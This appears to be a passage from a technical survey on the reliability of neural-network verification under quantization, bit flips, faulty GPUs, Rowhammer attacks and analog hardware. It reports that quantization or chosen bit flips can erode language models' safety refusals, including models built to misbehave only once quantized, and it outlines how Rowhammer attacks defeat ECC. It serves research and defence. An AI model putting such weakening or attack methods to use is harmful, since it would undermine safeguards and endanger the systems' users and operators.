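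Giacobbe and colleagues' verifier depends on integer addition being associative. Solvers were slow when the formula added the products in one long chain, so the researchers rearranged each sum into a balanced tree. With integers this changes only the solver's speed, but with floating-point numbers it would have changed the function being verified. The balanced version took up to 16 hours per question, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes, while the chain version timed out on every question above 6 bits.

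### The difficulty and scale of exact verification

Henzinger and colleagues asked whether these long running times came from immature tools or from the problem itself. They proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the required property can be any logical formula over the output bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, however long the computation takes, and its hardest problems are probably harder than the NP-complete ones. Since verification in real arithmetic is NP-complete for linear properties, many readers concluded that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder.

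However, the proof relies on numbers that no real chip uses. It encodes a logical puzzle in which k variables can take every combination of true and false, and it stores all 2ᵏ cases in single numbers that are 2ᵏ bits long. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledged that their formulas can express more than practical properties usually need. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved that verifying quantized networks is NP-complete for linear properties such as robustness, as it is for real-valued networks. With a fixed number of bits, it remains NP-complete even for properties of individual bits, partly because a counterexample is then a short input that a verifier can check quickly by running the network on it.

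Better encodings have helped in practice. Henzinger and colleagues simplified the formulas for a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. Their method solved all 99 questions at the smallest attack radius and 55.7% of those at a radius four times as large. The older method solved 92.9% and 1.0% with the same solver.

Mistry and colleagues switched to mixed-integer programming, which has no operation for shifting bits. Their solution is to require an integer ζ to satisfy

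η − c ≤ ζ ≤ η,

where η is the unrounded result and c is slightly less than 1. For example, shifting 55 right by two places gives 13.75. With c = 0.75, ζ must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it can only be 13. The largest network they tested had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 269,000 parameters. Using eight threads and a limit of one hour per question, the solver answered all 100 robustness questions for one such network, while an SMT method answered none. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, however, it timed out on 20 of 180 questions and the SMT method on only 5.

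The formulas describe the integer network exactly, but the solver works in double precision, the weakness that Zombori and colleagues exploited in MIPVerify. For the 8-bit networks in most of the tests, c is far enough below 1 that this probably doesn't matter. For 16-bit numbers, the recommended c is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ below 1, but Mistry and colleagues set the solver to accept any value within 10⁻⁹ of an integer, so it could in principle accept the wrong integer.

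Huang and colleagues combined an exact integer method with a quick search for counterexamples and an interval analysis, and handled networks more than twice as large as any that earlier exact methods had verified. These networks are still far smaller than the largest one in the 2026 competition for ordinary verifiers, let alone a language model.

Bounding how far the quantized outputs can differ from the original ones takes less computation. If the margin proved for the original network is more than twice that difference, the certificate also holds for the quantized network. Debbas and colleagues compute these bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs and on earlier rounding errors. Their fastest version took an average of 2 milliseconds on ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden neurons. A slower version gave error intervals with an average width of 1.4 when the inputs could move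 by about 0.01. When the inputs could move by 0.1, the width grew to 706, and the better of the methods they compared gave 435. The bounds are therefore most useful for small input regions.

### Safety behaviour of quantized language models

For language models, the evidence comes from tests instead of proofs. Developers usually evaluate a chat model at full precision, but many people run a 4-bit copy. Kaya notes that a third party has often made this copy with a single command.

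Quantization mostly changes decisions that were already close. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of the changed decisions had an original margin less than twice the typical quantization noise. These changes can be hard to detect from accuracy alone. Simple 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of the decisions of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model acting as a judge, but raised its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points because it corrected 96 mistakes and introduced 94 new ones.

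*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) also found that rounding the weights of a compact decision model is more likely to change decisions whose original margins were small. At each precision, rounding lowered the margins by a roughly constant amount, about 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, and added noise. Earlier work on 16 language models proposed instead that quantization shrinks margins towards zero, so the pattern may depend on the model.

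Refusals of harmful requests can change greatly while other measures of quality stay the same. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The table shows these hidden failures by format. It also shows the largest change in refusals according to a judge model, which is a different measure from the one behind the 12-to-68-point range.

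| Format | Models tested | Hidden failures | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The remaining hidden failure was in a 3-bit format. A second judge model agreed with the first on 89.9% of the answers it checked, and its labels did not remove any of the nine hidden failures. No human checked the labels.

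Kaya found smaller changes, in both directions. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and registered the main tests in advance. When the first few words of a harmful answer were already written, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued it more often than the original did. The increase was 6.2 points when a judge model labelled the answers and 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error, when humans did. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training) fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change.

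Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise. The average effect was then close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error pushed behaviour in the opposite direction, and doubling the errors made the shift larger. The effects therefore depend on the specific pattern of rounding errors, and an attacker can exploit this by making a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

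This may explain why the two studies disagree about the same model. Kadadekar found that AWQ reduced Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 22.7 points, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ. The prompts differed, and the two AWQ versions may contain different rounding errors. Both studies found that 8-bit versions and Q4_K_M caused little overall change in the models they tested. Model size may also matter. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports fewer changed refusals in larger models, but it detected refusals by keyword, a crude method.

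Even 8-bit weights can change individual answers. In Kaya's test with prewritten openings, the 8-bit versions changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates did not shift significantly. Standard quality checks can also miss a real shift in behavior. Applying half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B barely changed the probabilities it assigned to ordinary text but reduced its compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points. Kaya recommends testing each quantized version directly against its original.

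## Bit flips and faulty processors

Even a bit-exact proof about a quantized network assumes that memory still holds the verified weights and that the chip calculates correctly. Radiation, ageing and low supply voltage can flip bits in memory, and attackers can flip them deliberately by disturbing neighbouring memory cells. Some processors also occasionally return wrong results without reporting an error.

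### The effect of a single flip

The damage depends on the number format and on which bit flips. FP32 stores 0.5 with the exponent bits 01111110, which stand for 126. The format subtracts 127, so the value is 2⁻¹. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent bits become 11111110, or 254, and the weight jumps to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity. If the last significand bit flips instead, 0.5 changes by only about 0.00000006.

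The 8-bit integer 85 is 01010101 in binary. In the usual encoding the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives −128 + 85 = −43. This moves the value by 128 steps, the most that a single flip can move an 8-bit weight.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati et al., 2026) derives the expected squared error of a neuron when every stored bit flips independently with a small probability. For integer weights, each bit's contribution is roughly proportional to the square of its place value, so the top bit of an 8-bit weight accounts for about three-quarters of the error. Floating-point weights can suffer rarer but far larger errors, because a flip in the exponent multiplies the weight. The analysis therefore supports using low precision where flips are likely, including on many small devices that lack the resources for the strong error-correcting codes (ECC) servers use. Real faults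 can hit several bits together, which the formulas do not cover.

A single bit flip can make a certificate false. For the two-neuron network in the first section, interval bounds certified class A for every input within 0.05 of (0.5, 0.3). If the sign bit of the weight on x₁ in class A's neuron flips, that neuron computes max(0, −x₁ + x₂) instead of max(0, x₁ + x₂), and its output is 0 for all of these inputs. Class B's neuron still outputs at least 0.1, so the network predicts class B for every input the certificate covers.

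### Processors that miscalculate

A processor with a defective or worn circuit can get a multiplication wrong and continue without reporting an error. This is silent data corruption. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory does not catch it when the fault is in the arithmetic, because ECC checks that memory returns the bits the processor stored, and a wrong product is stored with valid check bits.

The published rates come from very large fleets and training runs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that about 1 in 1,000 machines in Meta's fleet are affected. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100 GPUs and, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption. That is one every nine days, close to Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*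 (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent corruption. Papers from spring 2026 still use figures from these training runs as references, although the runs are a few years old.

Six events in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs is about one per 400 years of GPU time. The true rate is probably higher, because this count would miss any error that altered some numbers without stopping the job. The faults are also spread unevenly across machines. If 1 machine in 1,000 is defective, most users will never receive wrong results from this cause, while a few may receive them repeatedly. Factory stress tests do not remove every such machine, and *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training loads can bring out defects that would probably pass those tests.

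Corruption during training can harm a model's quality. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that one corrupted gradient, the computed correction to the weights, can contaminate the update on every machine. A certificate issued after training remains valid, because the verifier checks whatever weights the training produced. But it may not hold if a fault occurs later, while the network is processing an input. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also run on GPUs, and a defective GPU can compute a wrong bound.

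*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* studied these errors by simulating defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using three million hours of simulator time. It found errors in several bits at once and errors that line up across a warp, a group of 32 threads that execute the same instruction. A proof that allows for only one wrong bit would not cover these errors.

Software can catch some errors by looking for implausible values or repeating part of a calculation. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested both checks by injecting faults while two small language models were training. The checks detected 71% of the faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Small faults were harder to detect. In the Llama model, the checks caught 86% of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers but only 43% of those that corrupted ten. The repeated calculations caught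 every fault in the part of the model they covered, so the missed faults were in the parts that the program did not recompute.

### Error-correcting memory and Rowhammer

ECC adds check bits to each block of data so that only some bit patterns are valid. A very small code might store 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111. If memory returns 0001, the hardware corrects it to 0000, the nearest valid pattern. The pattern 0011 is equally far from both, so the hardware can only report an error. But if three bits of 0000 flip to give 0111, the hardware changes the block to 1111, which is the wrong value, and reports a successful correction. Real codes use far fewer check bits for each data bit, but the common type also corrects one flip, detects two, and can miscorrect three.

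Three flips in one block are very unlikely to happen by chance, but an attacker may be able to cause them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and accessing one row repeatedly in quick succession can drain charge from nearby rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

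*GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight bit flips in four memory banks of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Error correction (ECC) was off, and the attack assumes that the attacker's program shares the GPU with the victim's. A single flip in the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight, which would turn 0.5 into 32,768, caused accuracy drops of 56% to 80% in five well-known image classifiers. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small number of chosen flips can also remove a language model's safety training.

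Nvidia advised customers to turn on ECC, which repairs isolated flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC is not always enough. With ECC off, its stronger attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), whereas *GPUHammer* had found 16 per gigabyte. The new flips included 387 pairs and two triples that each fell within a single 16-byte block, the block size the team inferred for Nvidia's ECC.

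The team could test only the A6000 with ECC on, because the cloud service hosting the other three cards did not offer the setting. Across four memory banks, the A6000 reported 94 errors that it could detect but not correct, about one per hour. It also had one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the hardware changed a fourth, then recorded the error as corrected. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack defeated ECC on all four cards and lists the 387 pairs among the ECC failures. The paper does not support this, since those pairs come from the tests with ECC off.

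After a detected error, the GPU stops every program and needs a reset, so the usual result is lost service. But stopping takes about 10 milliseconds, and a running program can use the corrupted data during that time. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues used both detected and silent errors to take control of the host computer from an ordinary user's program. The silent error worked even when the computer's IOMMU, which limits the GPU's access to main memory, was on, while detected errors worked only when it was off. They did not use these errors to alter a neural network, but an attacker who controls the host can replace the whole model.

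Much less is known about data-centre cards, which mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The attack caused no flips on an A30, the only HBM card tested, or on several other cards with GDDR6 or GDDR6X memory. The team did not test the A100 or H100. The Next Web reports that Nvidia also found no flips on cards with HBM2e, a newer version of HBM.

HBM may still be vulnerable despite these results. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips needed about 20,000 accesses to a neighbouring row before a bit flipped, not far above the 12,000 to 16,000 needed on the GDDR6 cards. The A30's built-in defences may have stopped only this particular attack. ECC on the A100 and later server cards has the same basic limits, so a triple flip could get through there too if someone found a way to cause one.

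OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. It advises operators to keep ECC and the IOMMU on and to deal with shared GPUs first. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger error-correcting codes would help, but they would take more memory and time than the current one, which already uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

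### Proofs that allow for altered weights

A verifier can include bit flips in the property it proves. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that a quantized network gives the right answer on every input in a region even if an attacker flips bits in some of its parameters (weights and biases). Two settings limit how many parameters may change, which is one by default, and how many bits may flip in each.

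Checking every possible change separately would take too long. A network with 129,900 8-bit parameters has about a million possible single flips, and about 21 million ways to flip up to four bits in one parameter. BFAVerifier handles all the changes to one parameter together by replacing it with a range of values. For example, a single flip can turn 85 into −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. The tool then works as follows:

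1. Cover the possible values with one negative and one non-negative interval, here the single value −43 and the interval [21, 117]. The bounds would be looser for one interval containing both signs.
2. Pass each interval through the network together with the input region, using linear bounds similar to those of DeepPoly. If the correct class always wins, no allowed flip in this parameter can change the answer.
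3. If the result is inconclusive, cut the interval in half and try each half separately, repeating this as necessary.
4. Give any parameters that remain unresolved to a MILP solver, which considers the exact values.

The last step is useful because [21, 117] also contains values such as 50 that no single flip can produce. The solver instead writes the altered weight as

85 + (−43 − 85)·δ₁ + (21 − 85)·δ₂ + …

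with one term for each possible value. Every δ is 0 or 1, and exactly one δ among all the unresolved parameters equals 1. If no combination of an input and a flip gives a wrong answer, the network is safe. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks in principle. In practice, the solver is Gurobi, one of those that Zombori and colleagues fooled with rounding errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, but report results for only a sample of the parameters in the largest ones. In those samples, the method proved 95% to 99% of the parameters safe, depending on the size of the input region and the number of flipped bits. The method took about 15 GPU hours for the 8-bit networks, compared with 488 for checking each change separately.

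A random bit flip in one of these networks would therefore usually be harmless. But the network is safe from an attacker only if every parameter is safe, which is much harder to achieve. The table shows results for complete networks. All the properties held before any bits flipped.

| Networks | Questions | Proved safe | Broken by changing one parameter | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers, 30 to 250 hidden neurons | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
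| ACAS Xu collision avoidance, 300 hidden neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digit classifier, 300 hidden neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digit classifier, 500 hidden neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The first row covers 8-bit networks with one flipped bit and no change to the image. The other rows include attacks on up to four bits, and the last two also include small changes to the image. The ACAS Xu networks were retrained versions of the originals. A change to one parameter could break most of their properties, even though on average at least 98% of the parameters were safe.

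The larger digit classifiers did better, but size did not reliably predict robustness. Among the small classifiers, BFAVerifier proved robustness on all 20 questions for a network with five layers of 30 neurons, but found a successful attack on all 20 for a network with five layers of 50. When a proof fails, the tool lists the parameters it could not prove safe, so an engineer can concentrate protection on those.

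Zhang and colleagues allowed only one altered parameter because the Rowhammer tools they considered could typically flip only one bit. At the rate of attacker-flippable bits in *GPUHammer*, the memory holding 129,900 8-bit parameters would contain 0.002 such bits on average. At the rates in *GPUThor*, it would contain roughly 9 to 46 with ECC off, although the number also depends on the stored data.

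ECC would correct most of these flips, but the silent error on the A6000 changed four bits in one 16-byte block. Such a block can hold sixteen 8-bit weights, so one ECC failure could alter several weights. Allowing for just two altered parameters would require checking about 8.4 billion pairs in this network, and Zhang and colleagues leave an efficient way of grouping them to future work. Their proofs also cover only errors in stored parameters, not miscalculations by the processor.

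### Checks on stored weights

Another approach is to detect changes while the network is in use. When verifying the network, the operator records a checksum, a short number computed from the stored weights, and computes it again later. If the two differ, the weights have changed. This also catches errors on disk. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 2007 study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which researchers wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted.

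A checksum that just adds up the weights can miss errors that cancel. If one flip raises a weight by 64 and another lowers a different weight by 64, the sum stays the same. A cryptographic hash would almost certainly reveal the change. But no checksum of the weights can detect a flip that happens after the check, or an arithmetic error when the processor runs the network.

Some methods repair the weights as well. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores the check bits in the least significant bits of less sensitive layers, so the model needs no extra memory. Those layers have room to protect at most about 48% of the weights. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, about the same as random guessing, and the repair restored it to 94.9%. The basic fault model assumes that the layers holding the check bits stay free of errors.

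Hiding the check bits changes some weights, so the verifier has to check the modified network. The code also protects only the top few bits of each weight, so smaller changes can remain after the repair. If they do, a certificate for the exact stored weights no longer applies, even if accuracy is back to normal.

### Checks on the calculation

Tahmasivand and colleagues test a language model by feeding it a fixed input of about 200 tokens and comparing the final layer's output with a stored reference. Their method detected more than 94% of single bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and it added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. The flips it missed probably had too little effect on the output for that input to be detected, but they could still matter for another input. The test can also miss a brief fault that affects a user's request and disappears before the test runs.

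The comparison is exact, so the test has to use the same kernels, batch size and type of GPU every time to avoid false alarms. The checks may also need to be frequent, because with ECC off, the attack in *GPUThor* found flips it could exploit in less than a minute. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals can be safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing an earlier figure of about 30 hours per memory bank for one effective flip.

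A different kind of checksum can test each matrix multiplication as it happens. Suppose that A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying these by B gives

4·5 + 6·7 = 62 and 4·6 + 6·8 = 72.

These must equal the column sums of the product, 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If the chip returned 51 instead of 50, the second column would add up to 73, revealing the error. A similar check on the rows would show that the error is in the second row, so the program could find the wrong entry and correct it. The check adds little arithmetic for large matrices, because the number of operations it needs grows with the square of their size, while the number needed for the multiplication grows with the cube.

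If A contains the weights, the operator should compute A's column sums from the verified copy and store them. The check can then detect a bit flip in the weights as well as a wrong multiplication. If the program instead computes the sums from weights that have already changed, both sides of the comparison use the same wrong values and the check passes.

With floating-point numbers, the two sides round differently, so the check needs a tolerance and will miss errors smaller than the tolerance. Integer networks avoid this problem if their accumulators are wide enough. In either format, the check can miss errors that cancel within a column, and it does not cover non-linear operations such as the ReLU.

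Running the whole calculation twice covers those operations too, but a chip with a permanent defect may produce the same error both times. Using a second chip makes this less likely but requires about twice the computing resources. For floating-point networks, both chips must also add numbers in the same order.

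## Analog and in-memory computing

A digital chip without faults gets exactly the same result whenever it repeats the same operations in the same order. Analog in-memory computing gives up this property to save energy. An analog chip computes with currents that flow through the memory cells where the weights are stored, so it doesn't spend energy moving the weights to separate arithmetic units. Physical noise therefore affects every result, even in a chip without faults.

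### How a crossbar multiplies

The main component is a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage, so that current represents a weight multiplied by an input. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on their shared wire to give a dot product.

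For example, if a column has two cells with conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, and their rows are at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, each cell passes 2 microamperes and the column wire carries 4. Conductances can't be negative, so chips use separate cells for the positive and negative parts of a weight and subtract one current from the other. All the currents in a column add at once, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as it can on GPUs.

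Digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages, and analog-to-digital converters turn the resulting currents back into numbers. Digital circuits usually handle the other operations, such as ReLU.

The evidence on analog language models comes from simulations, not from chips in everyday use, and the chips that researchers have tested are small. One IBM research chip holds about 4.2 million weights, in 64 cores of 256 × 256 weights each, so storing a language model with 1 billion parameters would take about 240 of these chips. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of noise-resistant training on real analog chips had covered only networks with fewer than 50 million parameters. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, October 2026) still describes the technology as a promising platform for running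 language models on devices.

### Sources of error

Writing an exact conductance into a cell is difficult, so chips use write-verify, which sets the cell, reads it back and corrects it until the value is close enough. The remaining error, called programming noise, persists until the cell is reprogrammed. It is the largest source of error in the IBM chip, which uses phase-change memory. In that chip, cells with a high conductance have larger absolute errors, but smaller errors relative to the stored value.

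Read noise is random fluctuation in the cells and circuits that changes the result between runs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) notes that experimenters cannot set the conductances directly and can only observe random outcomes of programming. A verifier therefore can't read the chip's exact weights from a file. An operator can estimate them from measured inputs and outputs, but read noise affects those measurements too.

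Because the wires also have resistance, cells far from the voltage source receive slightly less than the intended voltage. The loss depends on how much current the other cells draw, so changing one weight can slightly alter the effect of its neighbours. Temperature changes the conductances as well, so a test in a cool laboratory may not show how the chip will behave in a hot car.

Some cells are stuck at one value. In simulations with *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), stuck cells reduced accuracy more than drift or variation between cells did. Training against adversarial inputs may make this problem worse. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set random weights of a small digit classifier to zero in software. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy at a lower fault rate than the ordinary one. With 40% of its weights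 at zero, its accuracy averaged 70% over five runs with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the damage depends heavily on which cells fail.

Finally, the converters have limited resolution. An 8-bit converter that covers the range from −10 to 10 has steps of about 0.08, and it clips anything outside that range. Many digital systems choose a new range for each token, but according to Büchel and colleagues, this takes too many resources on an analog chip, which normally uses fixed ranges. More precise analog circuits would help, but their power use and area grow exponentially with precision.

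### Drift

The conductance of phase-change memory falls over time. The usual model is

G(t) = G₀ (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ after programming and ν sets the speed of the drift. With ν = 0.05, a millionfold increase in time gives

(10⁶)^(−0.05) = 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50,

so the conductance halves. If the first measurement is one second after programming, this takes about 11.6 days. The next halving takes another millionfold increase, or about 32,000 years. Most of the change therefore comes soon after programming.

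Multiplying the chip's outputs by 2 after 11.6 days would recover the original values only if every cell drifted at the same rate, but ν varies between cells. Suppose two cells each store a weight of 1, with ν of 0.04 and 0.06. After 11.6 days they hold 0.575 and 0.436. Doubling the outputs gives effective weights of about 1.15 and 0.87, and no single factor can bring both back to 1. A classifier that compares the two could now give a different answer. Doubling the outputs also doubles any noise added after the cells, such as converter noise.

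### From a certificate to a probability

Suppose that a verifier has proved that an output Σ wᵢxᵢ is positive. On the chip, each weight is wᵢ + eᵢ, so the output is wrong by Σ eᵢxᵢ. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, their variances add up to σ²x₁² + σ²x₂² + …, and the standard deviation of the output is

σ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input.

With a margin of 0.5, an input of Euclidean length 10 and weight noise of σ = 0.02, the output has a standard deviation of 0.2. An error must then exceed 2.5 standard deviations in the harmful direction to change the sign, which has a probability of about 0.6%. With σ = 0.01, the error must exceed 5 standard deviations, and the probability falls to about 3 in 10 million. These figures treat the margin as a single noisy output. If it is the difference between two outputs with separate noisy weights,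 the probabilities rise to about 3.9% and 1 in 5,000.

The chance of a wrong answer is never zero, because a Gaussian error can be of any size. This rules out practical soundness, which covers every output the deployed network could produce. A guarantee for such a chip has to be either a probability or a proof that assumes a limit on the errors. It also has to specify when it applies, because the cells drift apart over time. If this drift doubles σ from 0.01 to 0.02, the chance of a wrong answer in the example rises more than 20,000-fold.

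The meaning of the probability depends on the type of noise. With programming noise, 0.6% of chips get this input wrong, and they do so every time. With read noise, every chip gets the input wrong in 0.6% of runs, and a majority vote over several runs would help. Even a probability of 3 in 10 million can matter with read noise. A camera system that processes 30 images a second, all with this margin, would make a mistake about every 32 hours.

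In a deep network, errors from early layers pass through later ones, so the simple formula no longer applies exactly. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) found in simulations that the changes in a network's final outputs still follow a Gaussian distribution, but left a mathematical proof to future work.

### Language models in simulation

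Büchel and colleagues tested how two language models would perform with programming noise like that of the IBM chip, repeating each test with 10 random draws of the noise. The table compares the original models with versions they retrained for analog hardware. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is one of the nine benchmarks in the average.

| Model and test | Original, no noise | Original, with noise | Retrained, with noise |
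|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6% | 30.8% |

Only the retrained models had to work with 8-bit converters in the tests, so the table probably understates the benefit of retraining. Retraining also made the results more consistent. The original Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score varied by about 8.1 points between noise draws, and the retrained model's by about 1.0. Since each draw represents one programming of the weights, two chips with the same original model could have noticeably different abilities.

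This retraining, called hardware-aware training, adds fresh random noise to the weights for each batch of training data, which favours weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. Büchel and colleagues used noise of about 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each channel. They also clipped unusually large weights, which helped more than the noise did. The largest weight determines how the chip maps weights to conductances, so a single outlier pushes most of the others into the low range, where noise is large relative to the stored value. Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs. Li and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It keeps the original weights fixed on the analog chip and trains a small set of additional ones. The method improved results in noisy simulations of Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

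A model that tolerates low precision may not tolerate noise. Büchel and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Phi-3-mini made with SpinQuant, which quantizes a model after training. It averaged 67.6% without noise but 43.7% with it, far below the unquantized original.

Noise can also affect safety behaviour. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82.0% of harmful prompts without noise and 73.3% with it, while the retrained version's refusal rate fell from 81.5% to 80.7%. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate rose from 77.0% to 79.1%, a change much smaller than the variation between noise draws.

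Performance can also collapse suddenly as noise increases. *FCDC* (2026) simulated the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on a proposed design that uses ferroelectric capacitors. Noise of 1.5% of a cell's full range raised perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text, by 6.5%. Noise of 3% raised it by 60%, and noise of 6% raised it by 21,200%. A model that narrowly passes a test could therefore fail badly after its hardware ages or heats up modestly.

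How a model generates text may affect its tolerance of analog weight errors. An ordinary language model commits to each token before choosing the next, while a diffusion language model fills in its text over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that diffusion models lose quality more gradually under these errors. It attributes this to diffusion models committing to tokens later, not to noise averaging out between rounds.

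### Noise as protection against attacks

Analog noise can also make a network less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran an image classifier on the IBM chip and tested it with three kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on the original FP32 network, a noise-trained FP32 version or a digital version with 4-bit weights. However, accuracy without attacks fell by about 4 percentage points, to 84.3%.

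The researchers had prepared these attacks on a software model of the chip. Attacks that used the chip itself worked better, but still less well than equivalent attacks on the digital version. They are also hard to carry out, because the attacker needs detailed measurements from inside the hardware, and the resulting images are specific to one chip. A larger language network, with about 125 million parameters, did not fit on the chip, so the evidence for it comes only from simulation.

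In simulations, noise that was fixed at programming protected the network as much as noise that changed from run to run. The size of the noise and whether its effect depended on the input mattered more. Noise added to the crossbar's output protected the network better than noise in its weights when both reduced accuracy by the same amount. Lammie and colleagues suggest that this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while the effect of output noise in their model does not.

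This protection is a tendency seen in measurements, not a guarantee. Randomized smoothing can prove robustness because it adds noise from a known distribution to the input, but analog noise differs between chips and changes as a chip ages. Lammie and colleagues also expect the protection to weaken as manufacturers make analog chips more precise.

### Rare combinations of small errors

Engineers usually test analog designs by simulating thousands of chips with random errors and averaging the results. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) looked for the worst chip instead. They assumed that write-verify keeps every weight within 0.03 of its target and used gradient descent to search for the combination of errors that reduces accuracy most. They tested six simulated networks with 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

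| Network and images | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random chips | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

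The search was also much faster, taking 2 days for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, compared with 160 days for the random simulations. The worst LeNet's wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.90, so a system that rejects low-confidence answers would miss most of them.

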